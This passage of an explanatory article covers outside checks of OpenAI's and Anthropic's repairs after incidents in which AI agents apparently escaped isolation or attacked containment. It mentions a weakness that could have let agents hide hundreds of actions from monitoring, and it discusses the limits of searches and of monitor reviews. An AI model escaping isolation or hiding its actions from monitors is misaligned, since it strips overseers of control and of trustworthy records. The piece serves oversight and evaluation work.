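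### Who has checked the repairs

Outsiders have examined what went wrong more thoroughly than they have tested the repairs.

| What needs checking | The company's own evidence | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's account of the July break-in | Internal investigation | Advisers including CrowdStrike validated key findings, and METR and Redwood Research assessed the agents' behaviour |
| OpenAI's containment and monitoring | Attacks by its own AI agents | METR and Redwood found several weaknesses, but by 22 October had not verified the fixes |
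| Anthropic's account of its incidents | Searches, reruns and analysis of the models | METR agreed in September to investigate |
| Anthropic's isolation checks and live monitor | Internal tests and reruns | No outside test reported by the company when it announced them |

METR and Redwood Research, which both study the safety of AI systems, found weaknesses at OpenAI, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected the safeguards on its released products.

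METR's agreement with Anthropic initially ran for eight weeks and let Anthropic employees share confidential information with METR. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in October that METR researchers had gained employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems. This access makes an independent check possible, but does not itself show whether a hazard has gone.

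Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed a set of tests with internet access. Staff discovered the gap while gathering material for METR's review, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

That second search also found the four known incidents again, which is like trying a voltage tester on a live source. This is a weak test, because a search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The incidents Anthropic already knew about may also have been easier to find. A stronger test would be to hide many varied, invented escapes among the records and count how many the search found.

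### What checking costs

The most visible drawback is delay. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer and its most capable models for 11 days in the autumn. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models covered. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in the spring, before the incidents came to light, and flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Whether these measures are worthwhile depends on how much harm they prevent, which nobody has measured.

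Checking also takes people's time. In Anthropic's large search, a first scan picked out 9.2 million records for closer review. At one minute each, reviewing them would have taken one person about 77 working years, so Claude reviewed them. But a reviewer from the same family of models as the original agent may accept the bad reasoning that misled that agent. An easy test would be to remove that reasoning from some of the records and see whether the reviewer's conclusions change.

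People can also become careless about frequent checks. Someone who tries a start button every day and never sees the machine move may begin to press it without watching the machine, or skip the check when a job is urgent. Anthropic had a similar problem with its training environments. Automated monitors flagged faulty ones, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

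Stricter criteria will slow reviewers down, and if most flags are false, reviewers may start to treat the criteria as a formality. Managers could instead occasionally plant a known fault and see whether reviewers catch it. This would measure how well the check works and give reviewers a reason to look, provided the planted faults were hard to tell from real ones and nobody left one in a working system.
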